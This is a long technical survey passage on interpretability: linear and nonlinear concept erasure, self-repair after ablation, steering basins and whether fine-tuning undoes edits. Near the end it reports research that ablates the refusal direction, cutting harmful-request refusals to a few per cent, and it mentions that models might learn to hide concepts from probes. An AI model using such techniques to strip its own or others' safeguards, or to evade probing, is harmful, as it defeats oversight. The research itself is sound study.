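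The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", because Claude's vocabulary splits the word. The Anthropic team therefore trained a model to describe activations in short phrases, each with its own direction. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a few phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent for the J-space, because the team first rescaled the activations to even out the variance across directions. But the 10 per cent comes from one vocabulary and one measure, so the part of an activation that the model could put into words may be larger.

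Viswanath also found no sharp boundary around the J-space part of a concept vector. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, as Anthropic had, injected each part and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model never named a concept from the remainder, even though the injection raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21. That multiplies the word's probability by about a billion, but a word can still be too improbable to say after such an increase. A separate tool that translates activations into text identified the concept nearly every time. As Viswanath allowed more vectors into the J-space part, the model's ability to report the concept rose smoothly, so any boundary between what the model can and cannot report depends partly on the researcher's choice.

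## What linear erasure removes and what it leaves readable

A concept may lie along many directions, so a researcher who wants to remove it has to know when to stop. One method, iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020), trains a linear probe, projects out its direction and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until the newest probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

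The method can delete more than it needs to. In the earlier two-number example, projecting out the first probe's direction left a gap between the two averages that a second probe could detect. Projecting out the second probe's direction as well removed the rest of the activation. Projecting out the difference-in-means vector, (2, 1), would have made the averages equal in one step and kept one of the two dimensions.

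Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measured this waste in BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per activation. They tried to remove part of speech, using 18 tags such as noun and verb. After 20 rounds, iterative nullspace projection had deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tag better than always guessing the most common one. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

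The erasure method also affected where part of speech seemed to matter in BERT. With LEACE, erasing part of speech at a single layer barely affected BERT's word predictions until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. With iterative nullspace projection, the damage peaked at layer 6. But that method deleted nearly half of the model's dimensions, which would probably do damage whatever the concept, so the layer 6 result is poor evidence about part of speech.

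### Why equal means defeat a linear probe

LEACE relies on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant guess, under any convex penalty, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Cross-entropy, which is used to train most probes, is one such penalty. With a convex penalty, the penalty for the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties. For example, if the right answer is 1 and the penalty is the squared error, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 have penalties of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while a prediction of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

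A linear probe predicts w·x + b from an activation x. Within one class, its average penalty is at least the penalty for its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for the class equals its prediction for the class's mean activation. If every class has the same mean μ, that prediction is w·μ + b for all of them, so the probe does no better than always predicting w·μ + b.

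The converse takes a little calculus. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency, pᵢ. Starting from that guess, the slope of the average penalty with respect to the probe's weights for class i is

pᵢ(μ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the mean activation of class i. If no linear probe beats the constant guess, all these slopes must be zero, so every class mean equals μ. If some class mean differs, a small change of weights along the slope lowers the penalty.

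All classes have the same mean activation exactly when the cross-covariance between activations and labels is zero. Let zᵢ be 1 for activations in class i and 0 for the rest, and let pᵢ be the fraction of activations in class i. The covariance between zᵢ and any coordinate of the activation is pᵢ times the difference between that coordinate's mean in class i and its overall mean. It is zero for every class and coordinate exactly when every class mean equals the overall mean.

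The theorem holds exactly for the data used to compute the means, and the result can carry over well to new data. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase one property of galaxies from a model's activations. In held-out galaxies, a new linear probe explained 90 per cent of that property's variance before the edit and none after it. However, the property was almost fully readable again one attention step later.

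An edit that only weakens a direction leaves the concept readable. If the edit halves the component along that direction, a new probe can double its weight on it and make the same predictions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves this for a family of edits that shrink components without deleting them.

### The smallest edit that makes the means equal

Many edits make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

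r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W whitens the activation by rescaling and mixing its entries so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P then projects the whitened activation onto the column space of W times the cross-covariance matrix, which keeps only the part that covaries with the concept. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. With k classes, P covers at most k − 1 directions, which is 17 for the 18 tags.

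For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d

where d is the difference-in-means vector and w is the direction from linear discriminant analysis. These were the two directions that disagreed by about 60 degrees in the two-number example. LEACE uses both, measuring the concept along w and subtracting along d.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which LEACE changes the activation less than an ordinary projection does. Let the concept z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the first number in the activation be +1 or −1 independently of z, and let the second number be the sum of the two. Only the second number covaries with z. Projecting it out sets it to 0, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number, which changes it by exactly z, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE can keep the part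 of the second number that the first predicts because the first is independent of z.

LEACE changes the activation less than any other linear edit that erases the concept. Each number in the activation can be written as a weighted sum of the whitened components. These are uncorrelated with variance 1, so when the weights change, the number's mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The components can be rotated so that only the first few covary with the concept. Any linear edit that erases the concept must set the weights on those to zero, and LEACE makes the smallest such edit by leaving all the other weights alone. The argument holds for each number separately, so LEACE is still the smallest edit if some numbers matter more than others.

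### A concept that LEACE leaves untouched

Suppose a model reads four phrases equally often: "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Its activation for each phrase has two numbers. The first is +1 if the phrase contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad". The second is +1 without "not" and −1 with it. A phrase is unfavourable when exactly one of the numbers is negative, so "unfavourable" is an exclusive-or concept.

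The favourable phrases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a mean of (0, 0). The unfavourable ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also with a mean of (0, 0). The cross-covariance is zero, so P is zero and r(x) = x. LEACE changes nothing, because by its own criterion there is nothing to remove. But two units of the kind found in feed-forward blocks can read the concept perfectly:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

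The sum is 2 for both favourable phrases and 0 for both unfavourable ones.

A linear rule can still be right 75 per cent of the time. If it classifies a phrase as favourable only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, it is wrong only about "not bad". This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear probe fitted to the optimum with a strictly convex loss gives every activation in the fitting data the same score. An evaluation that trains probes in the usual way would therefore miss the rule.

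A concept can also be linearly readable within groups but not overall. Suppose some number in the activation is higher on average for women than for men in nurses' biographies, lower by the same amount in surgeons', and the groups are equally large. Women and men then have the same overall mean, so LEACE does not change the number, but a linear probe trained only on nurses can read gender from it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate probes within each class of a task and found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within classes.

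Leakage of this kind may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues got on real biographies. Erasing gender from BERT's activations lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations, however, raised the gap again to 0.158.

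### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Belrose and colleagues could apply LEACE at every layer of a language model because it removes so few dimensions. They call this concept scrubbing. They work layer by layer from the first, fitting LEACE, editing the activations and passing them on, so that the next layer's eraser is fitted to the edited activations that layer will receive. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model might miss part of the concept.

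They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure perplexity, which they report in bits per byte (lower is better). The random control projects out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at each layer. SAL, an older method, also removes all linear information about the concept but ignores correlations between the numbers in an activation.

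| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

For LLaMA 7B, the rise from 0.69 to 1.73 means the probability the model gives to a typical byte falls from about 62 to 30 per cent. Erasing the random subspace had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

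The models clearly depend on something in the subspaces that LEACE removed, but the size of the effect is a poor measure of how much they depend on part of speech. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, yet SAL damaged every model far more, so much of its effect must have another cause. The same could be true of LEACE to a lesser degree. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the 2.66 bits of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than a baseline without context, so the edits probably also pushed these models into states they never normally enter.

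The control is also limited because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. On average, a random 17 of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions account for about 0.4 per cent of the variance, and the part-of-speech directions may account for much more.

At certain layers of some models, LEACE also made activations grow until the output became NaN (not a number). This can happen because LEACE's projection is oblique and, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen an activation. The team fixed this by mixing LEACE with SAL where necessary. The mixture still erases the concept because any weighted average of two linear erasers leaves the class means equal.

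### How much a nonlinear probe can still read

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured what linear erasure leaves behind in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased each of three concepts (sycophancy, gender and the safety of a response) at the middle layer of each model, giving 39 model-concept pairs, and then trained a small neural network to recover the concept. They also tracked a control for each concept, such as occupation for gender, and counted only edits that lowered the control's accuracy by no more than a set amount.

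With that limit set at one percentage point, the network's accuracy was on average 19.1 points away from the majority baseline after LEACE and 15.2 points away after iterative nullspace projection. Results differed widely between concepts in the same models. Linear erasure alone was almost enough for sycophancy. But the probe's accuracy was still 14.8 points above the baseline for gender and 11.5 points above it for safety, even after LEACE had equalised the class means and a second step had removed the two directions whose variance differed most between the classes.

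Adding nonlinear features, such as products of the numbers in an activation, and erasing linearly in the larger space can remove some concepts that ordinary linear erasure misses. The exclusive-or concept is one example, since x₁x₂ would become one of the features. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods protect only against probes that are linear in the chosen features. A probe that combines the features nonlinearly may still recover the concept.

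### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim for a stronger condition than equal means. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same in every class. It compares the similarity of activations within classes to their similarity between classes, using a measure for which the difference is zero only if the distributions are identical. The edit is still an ordinary projection, chosen by a nonlinear criterion. The better-performing version applies a form of LEACE first.

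The experiment compared the method with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, on BERT activations for about 400,000 biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. The table gives the accuracy of neural-network probes.

| Method | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
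| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Majority guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD nearly hides gender, but only by discarding at least four fifths of BERT's 768 dimensions. By a second measure, which estimates how much effort a probe needs to extract gender, FaRM and KRaM erased more than LEOPARD did. LEOPARD was less effective on tweets labelled by dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race. With 15 dimensions left, a probe could still identify the dialect 57.2 per cent of the time after LEOPARD, compared with 53.7 per cent after FaRM or KRaM, and sentiment was harder to read than after either. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

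MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, moves each activation separately. It trains a nonlinear probe, finds the direction in which a small step would most weaken the probe's prediction, and keeps only the part of that step that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. It takes up to 60 steps and retrains the probe every eight steps. The best version starts with LEACE and the variance step. It reduced the average distance from the baseline to 1.7 points in the 33 combinations where it stayed within the one-point limit. With a three-point limit, the average distance was 0.1 points in 37 combinations. Without the restriction to natural directions, the distance was still 6 to 10 points.

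These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. The network that tested for leakage had 128 hidden units, so it was weaker than the 512-unit network that guided the erasure. For each combination, the team also reported the result from the step with the least leakage on the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data.

### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

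In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an activation into a code of 512 numbers and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. Since the second network is given the label, the code need not contain the concept, but it must contain everything else needed to rebuild the activation. The training objective also penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the concept.

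On BERT's biographies, a probe recovered gender from the code about 56 per cent of the time and occupation about 74 per cent. At a similar level of gender leakage, the method of Akbari and colleagues kept occupation accuracy at only 56 per cent, or 61 when it could use the occupation labels. These figures come from the best of five training runs. To check that the result didn't depend on one kind of probe, Simai and colleagues trained three more on the erased codes:

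| Probe | Gender (biographies) | Dialect (tweets, mention task) | Dialect (tweets, sentiment task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

All three came within about 3 points of the majority guess on the biographies, and occupation could still be predicted with 73 to 75 per cent accuracy. The strongest probe varied across datasets. In the mention task, where the code should preserve whether a tweet mentions another user, the neural network scored less than 3 points above the baseline and the nearest-neighbour probe more than 7. An evaluation that used only the neural network would have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour probe found.

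Simai and colleagues also tested whether the code and the concept were independent without training a probe, using 20 separate samples of tweets from each task. If the two were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail the test by chance. None failed with 1,000 tweets per sample, but when each sample had 5,000 tweets, 13 of the 20 failed in the mention task and 10 in the sentiment task. So some information about dialect remains, but it takes thousands of examples to detect.

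The code cannot go back into the model, because it has a different number of dimensions from the activation. The second network can turn it back into an activation, but only by putting in some value of the concept. When the team did this at every step while Qwen2.5-7B was generating text, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the concept did similar damage, so the problem was the reconstruction. A larger code brought perplexity down to 10.9. A method that erases a concept well from stored activations may therefore not produce a usable edit inside a running model.

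### The cost to correlated concepts

Even the best erasure method loses some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much information about the original activation can remain if the erased version contains none about the concept. For activations X and concept A, the limit is H(X|A), the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. Keeping u bits, where u is above this limit, leaks at least u − H(X|A) bits about the concept.

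In the four-phrase example, the phrases are equally likely, so the activation holds 2 bits, and favourability accounts for 1 of them. Perfect erasure can therefore keep at most 1 bit. Keeping only the first number reaches this limit, because knowing whether the adjective is "good" or "bad" doesn't help anyone guess whether the phrase is favourable. However, it removes all information about "not". This edit is an ordinary projection, so a linear edit can sometimes prevent every probe from recovering favourability, but the class means don't show which projection to use.

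Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder's code reaches the same limit, keeping all H(X|A) bits, if the second network reconstructs every activation perfectly and the code is exactly independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is often false.

Suppose a group of 100 men has 80 surgeons and 20 nurses, and a group of 100 women has 20 surgeons and 80 nurses. Gender can then be guessed from occupation with 80 per cent accuracy. To hide gender completely, an eraser has to make the apparent mix of occupations the same for men and women. If it shows half of each group as surgeons, at least 30 men and 30 women appear in the wrong occupation. No other common mix does better, so occupation can be read correctly for at most 70 per cent of people. A drop in occupation accuracy after gender erasure therefore does not necessarily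 mean the method is faulty.

Simai and colleagues found a similar constraint in real text. On their set of prompts, the topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50, so lowering a toxicity probe's accuracy below that level must remove some information about the topic. They also ran a simulation in which they controlled the correlation between the concept and one other variable. After erasure, a probe for the concept stayed at chance at every level of correlation. Almost all the other information lost was about the correlated variable, and this loss grew gradually with the correlation.

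### Whether general nonlinear erasure is possible

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arise, it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, so extracting it would require breaking the encryption.

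In a longer version of the exclusive-or concept, an activation contains 30 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the concept is present when an even number of them are negative. All 30 numbers together determine whether the concept is present, but any 29 of them are useless for predicting it. Networks trained by gradient descent usually fail to learn rules like this from a few thousand examples, so every probe could perform at chance while the concept was fully present. Someone who knew the rule could erase the concept by deleting any one of the numbers.

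The newer results don't refute the conjecture. They show that particular probes fail on a few datasets, and the independence test on tweets found remaining information. The guarantee from Simai and colleagues also depends on an assumption about how the data are generated, which is the kind of knowledge the conjecture allows for. But the worst case may be rare in practice, since ordinary training doesn't reward a language model for hiding gender or sycophancy from probes. Belrose and colleagues mention that this could change if developers scrubbed a concept from a model's activations during training, because the model might learn to encode it in a form that linear erasure doesn't remove.

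## Whether later layers restore or resist what was edited

An edit can remove a concept completely at one layer and still change the model's behaviour very little. Sometimes this is because another route, such as an unedited token, carries the same information. But the rest of the model can also respond to the edit, and researchers use terms like self-repair and error correction for several different responses. Later parts of the model may compensate for a removed part. Layers may shrink an unusual disturbance regardless of what it represents. A model that has written a few off-topic sentences may also return to the question because those sentences are now part of the text it is continuing.

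### When removing a part costs less than expected

Much of the early evidence for self-repair came from finding total effects that were smaller than direct effects. The direct effect of a part, such as an attention layer, is what its output adds to a word's score while every other part stays the same. The total effect is the change in the score when a researcher replaces that output and lets all later parts recompute. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the right word's score, and a later layer adds 1 more in response to that output. Removing the first layer then lowers the score by 3 points, so one would expect total effects to be at least as large as direct ones.

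In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers partly made up for edits to most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer or feed-forward block at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this at middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the top word's lost score. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. For example, when the team removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 largely took over. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top word's score and now lowered it less. The recovery occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts of a model off during training, which an earlier paper had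 given as the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the correct word's score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. They doubted that one mechanism could explain all this and identified two that contribute.

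One mechanism that partly offsets an edit is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the removal shortens the stream enough to scale up the remainder by 2 per cent. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

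The other mechanism is anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produce much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

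### Ablation as a dose

In anti-erasure, the opposing neuron is active all along, so no backup has to switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair in general works this way. They say researchers have missed this because ablation (removing a part of the model) compares only two states of the model, and nobody controls how far apart those states are.

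They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. They then put every possible edit of a core neuron on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one, and v the value that the researcher sets. The dose is

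λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other statement's value.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4 and the difference Δ is −4. A dose of 1 corresponds to the true statement's value and −1 to the false statement's. Setting the neuron to zero, which many researchers would call removing it, gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. If another pair has activations of 5 and 4, the same edit gives a dose of −9. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many statements gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. Projecting out a concept's direction also sets a component to zero, so its dose can vary in the same way.

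At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of a set of later neurons and weight directions supported the right answer. They did this by swapping the unit's value for the one it took on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recording how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. For doses between −1 and 1, this contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

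E = own + γλ

For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −1 in the unedited model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 after a full swap. These values all lie on the same line, but someone who compared only the unedited and swapped models would see a unit that first opposed the answer and then supported it. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level, and then rise.

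Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper when the core's output vector lined up with the weights through which the later unit reads the residual stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes the researchers checked.

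They also studied the circuit in GPT-2 Small where researchers first described backup heads. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Seven of the ten heads their edit could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is opposition that existed before the edit, but weaker evidence that all of it is. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task at a single token, and the team chose later units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of opposing units may be unusual. Five doses are also too few to distinguish a straight line from every other smooth curve.

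The objection about ablation strength doesn't invalidate the total effect. The total effect still measures how removing a part at that strength changes the model's behavior, including any compensation by later layers. But a small total effect doesn't mean the part did little, because later layers may have compensated for its removal.

None of these experiments removes a concept's direction from the whole residual stream, as linear erasure does. McGrath and colleagues edited whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda edited heads. Ahmad and colleagues came closest because they edited neurons, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector, but other parts of the model can still write along the same direction.

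### Layers that cancel or absorb a change

Layers sometimes correct each other even in an unedited model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show the pattern. When the team doubled a layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew nearly in proportion. The correction cancelled some components almost entirely and strengthened others by about half.

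Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very large vectors because later layers correct for changes. Consistent with this, the correction started to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's output. But they scaled the outputs of whole layers and didn't test steering vectors, which may lie along directions that the next layer doesn't correct.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed activations along single directions at layer 2 and measured the change near the end of the model. Small pushes had almost no effect, and the response grew quickly only beyond a certain size. They then compared difference-in-means directions, such as those for gender and wealth, with mixtures of two such directions. If only the size of a push mattered, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture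 would take effect at the same size as a pure direction. Mixtures of concept directions needed a larger push in all six models, while mixtures of random directions did not.

The difference is small, though. The paper expresses it as an exponent, which is 2 when mixtures and pure directions are equivalent. For the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, the exponent averaged 2.42, which means a push about 6 per cent larger for an equal mixture. Later layers therefore seem to respond only slightly differently to concept directions than to mixtures of them. The measured directions may be imperfect estimates of the ones the model uses, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

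### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped this absorption with circular probes. They take an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, and turn x towards u through a full circle without changing its length:

probe(θ) = |x| (cos θ · x/|x| + sin θ · u)

They pass every point on the circle through one or more layers and measure how quickly the output moves as the angle θ changes. Where it moves slowly, the layers squeeze nearby activations together. A stretch of slow movement between two stretches of fast movement is a basin, and the layers mostly remove a small push inside it. In some experiments they remove the earlier text, so attention has almost nothing to bring in and the effect comes mainly from the feed-forward blocks.

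Researchers tested whether natural activations are special by comparing them with synthetic ones that had similar statistics. Some were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as natural activations, and others were made by shuffling the values at each position independently across natural activations. Natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer for each of three models, this difference alone distinguished natural activations from the bell-shaped kind with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were much lower at some other layers, especially near the output.

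A ridge of fast movement separated two natural activations, while two synthetic ones generally shared a basin. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, the rate at which their length grew also approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving them towards natural regions. That is plausible, but growth in length is an indirect sign of where an activation is, and it could regain a normal length without regaining the right content.

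The account implies that a steering vector works when it moves an activation over a ridge into another basin, and that steering too strongly can overshoot. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the team found two basins, one with activations from refusals and the other with activations from compliant answers. Moving only the first token of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

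In a larger test, the team steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference-in-means vector from Chinese and English Wikipedia. For each token, the adaptive method chose a strength that put the activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the model's most likely next token over 10,000 tokens of each kind of text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

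| How the strength was chosen | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adapted to the basin | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token, with hindsight | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

On the other web text, adapting the strength reduced non-Chinese tokens by 1.6 percentage points (19 per cent in relative terms) and increased Chinese ones by 3.1 points (4 per cent), compared with the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the source of the tuning text, the gains were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. The adaptive method closed about two fifths of the gap between the fixed strength and the best possible one on the web text, but only about a tenth on Wikipedia. Basins therefore contain some useful information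 about how hard to steer. However, the comparison included no other practical rule for varying strength by token, so part of the gain may come from varying the strength rather than from using basins to set it.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a single natural activation from the desired behaviour is enough to produce that behaviour, as it might be if later layers keep an activation in whichever natural basin it enters. They had a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They gave each model prompts whose examples had mismatched answers, then replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from a matching prompt whose examples were correct. This raised the model's preference for the right answer by less than 2 per cent of the increase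 they got by also making the replacement at all the remaining layers.

The steering vectors that worked were far outside the natural range, at 77 times the length of the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in the Qwen model and 26 times in the Llama model. Edits of natural size did almost nothing. Later layers could have absorbed them, but attention could also explain the result, because it keeps bringing in information from the mismatched examples.

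### Answers that return to the question

A model can also correct itself in the text it generates. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering every generated token along one unrelated sparse-autoencoder direction. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still active.

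Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered trials, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent of all trials. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted successfully less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama is the largest of the five, but the models also differ in design and training, so size may not explain the difference. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures count only explicit restarts, not answers that drift back to the topic without one.

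The researchers also looked for sparse-autoencoder features that respond differently when an answer doesn't match its question. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The 26 features evidently contribute to the behaviour, but most restarts still occurred without them, and some of the features respond more to on-topic than to off-topic text.

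Off-topic text in the model's answer is enough to trigger a restart, so these results need not mean that the model detects the tampering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore seems to cause restarts by producing off-topic text, while making them rarer and less successful than they would be with the same text and no steering.

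The recovery after a restart is harder to explain. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text and 30.4 when they followed a clean, on-topic passage. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the recovery. Selection could explain some of the rest, because they count a case as resistance only if the later attempt is better, but they did not filter the other continuations for success.

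### Recovery after fine-tuning

Further training can also restore what an edit to a model's weights removed, though this kind of recovery is slower. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five models by changing the matrices that write to the residual stream. The full edit projects the refusal direction d out of everything these matrices write. The researchers used it on the three Llama models and used a weaker version, tuned for each layer, on the other two.

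The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models in two ordinary ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on sample answers, about 0.1 per cent of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trained them using a separate model's scores of their answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The last column is a control in which they fine-tuned the original model without removing the direction.

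| Model | Original | Direction removed | Removed, then supervised | Removed, then RLHF | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
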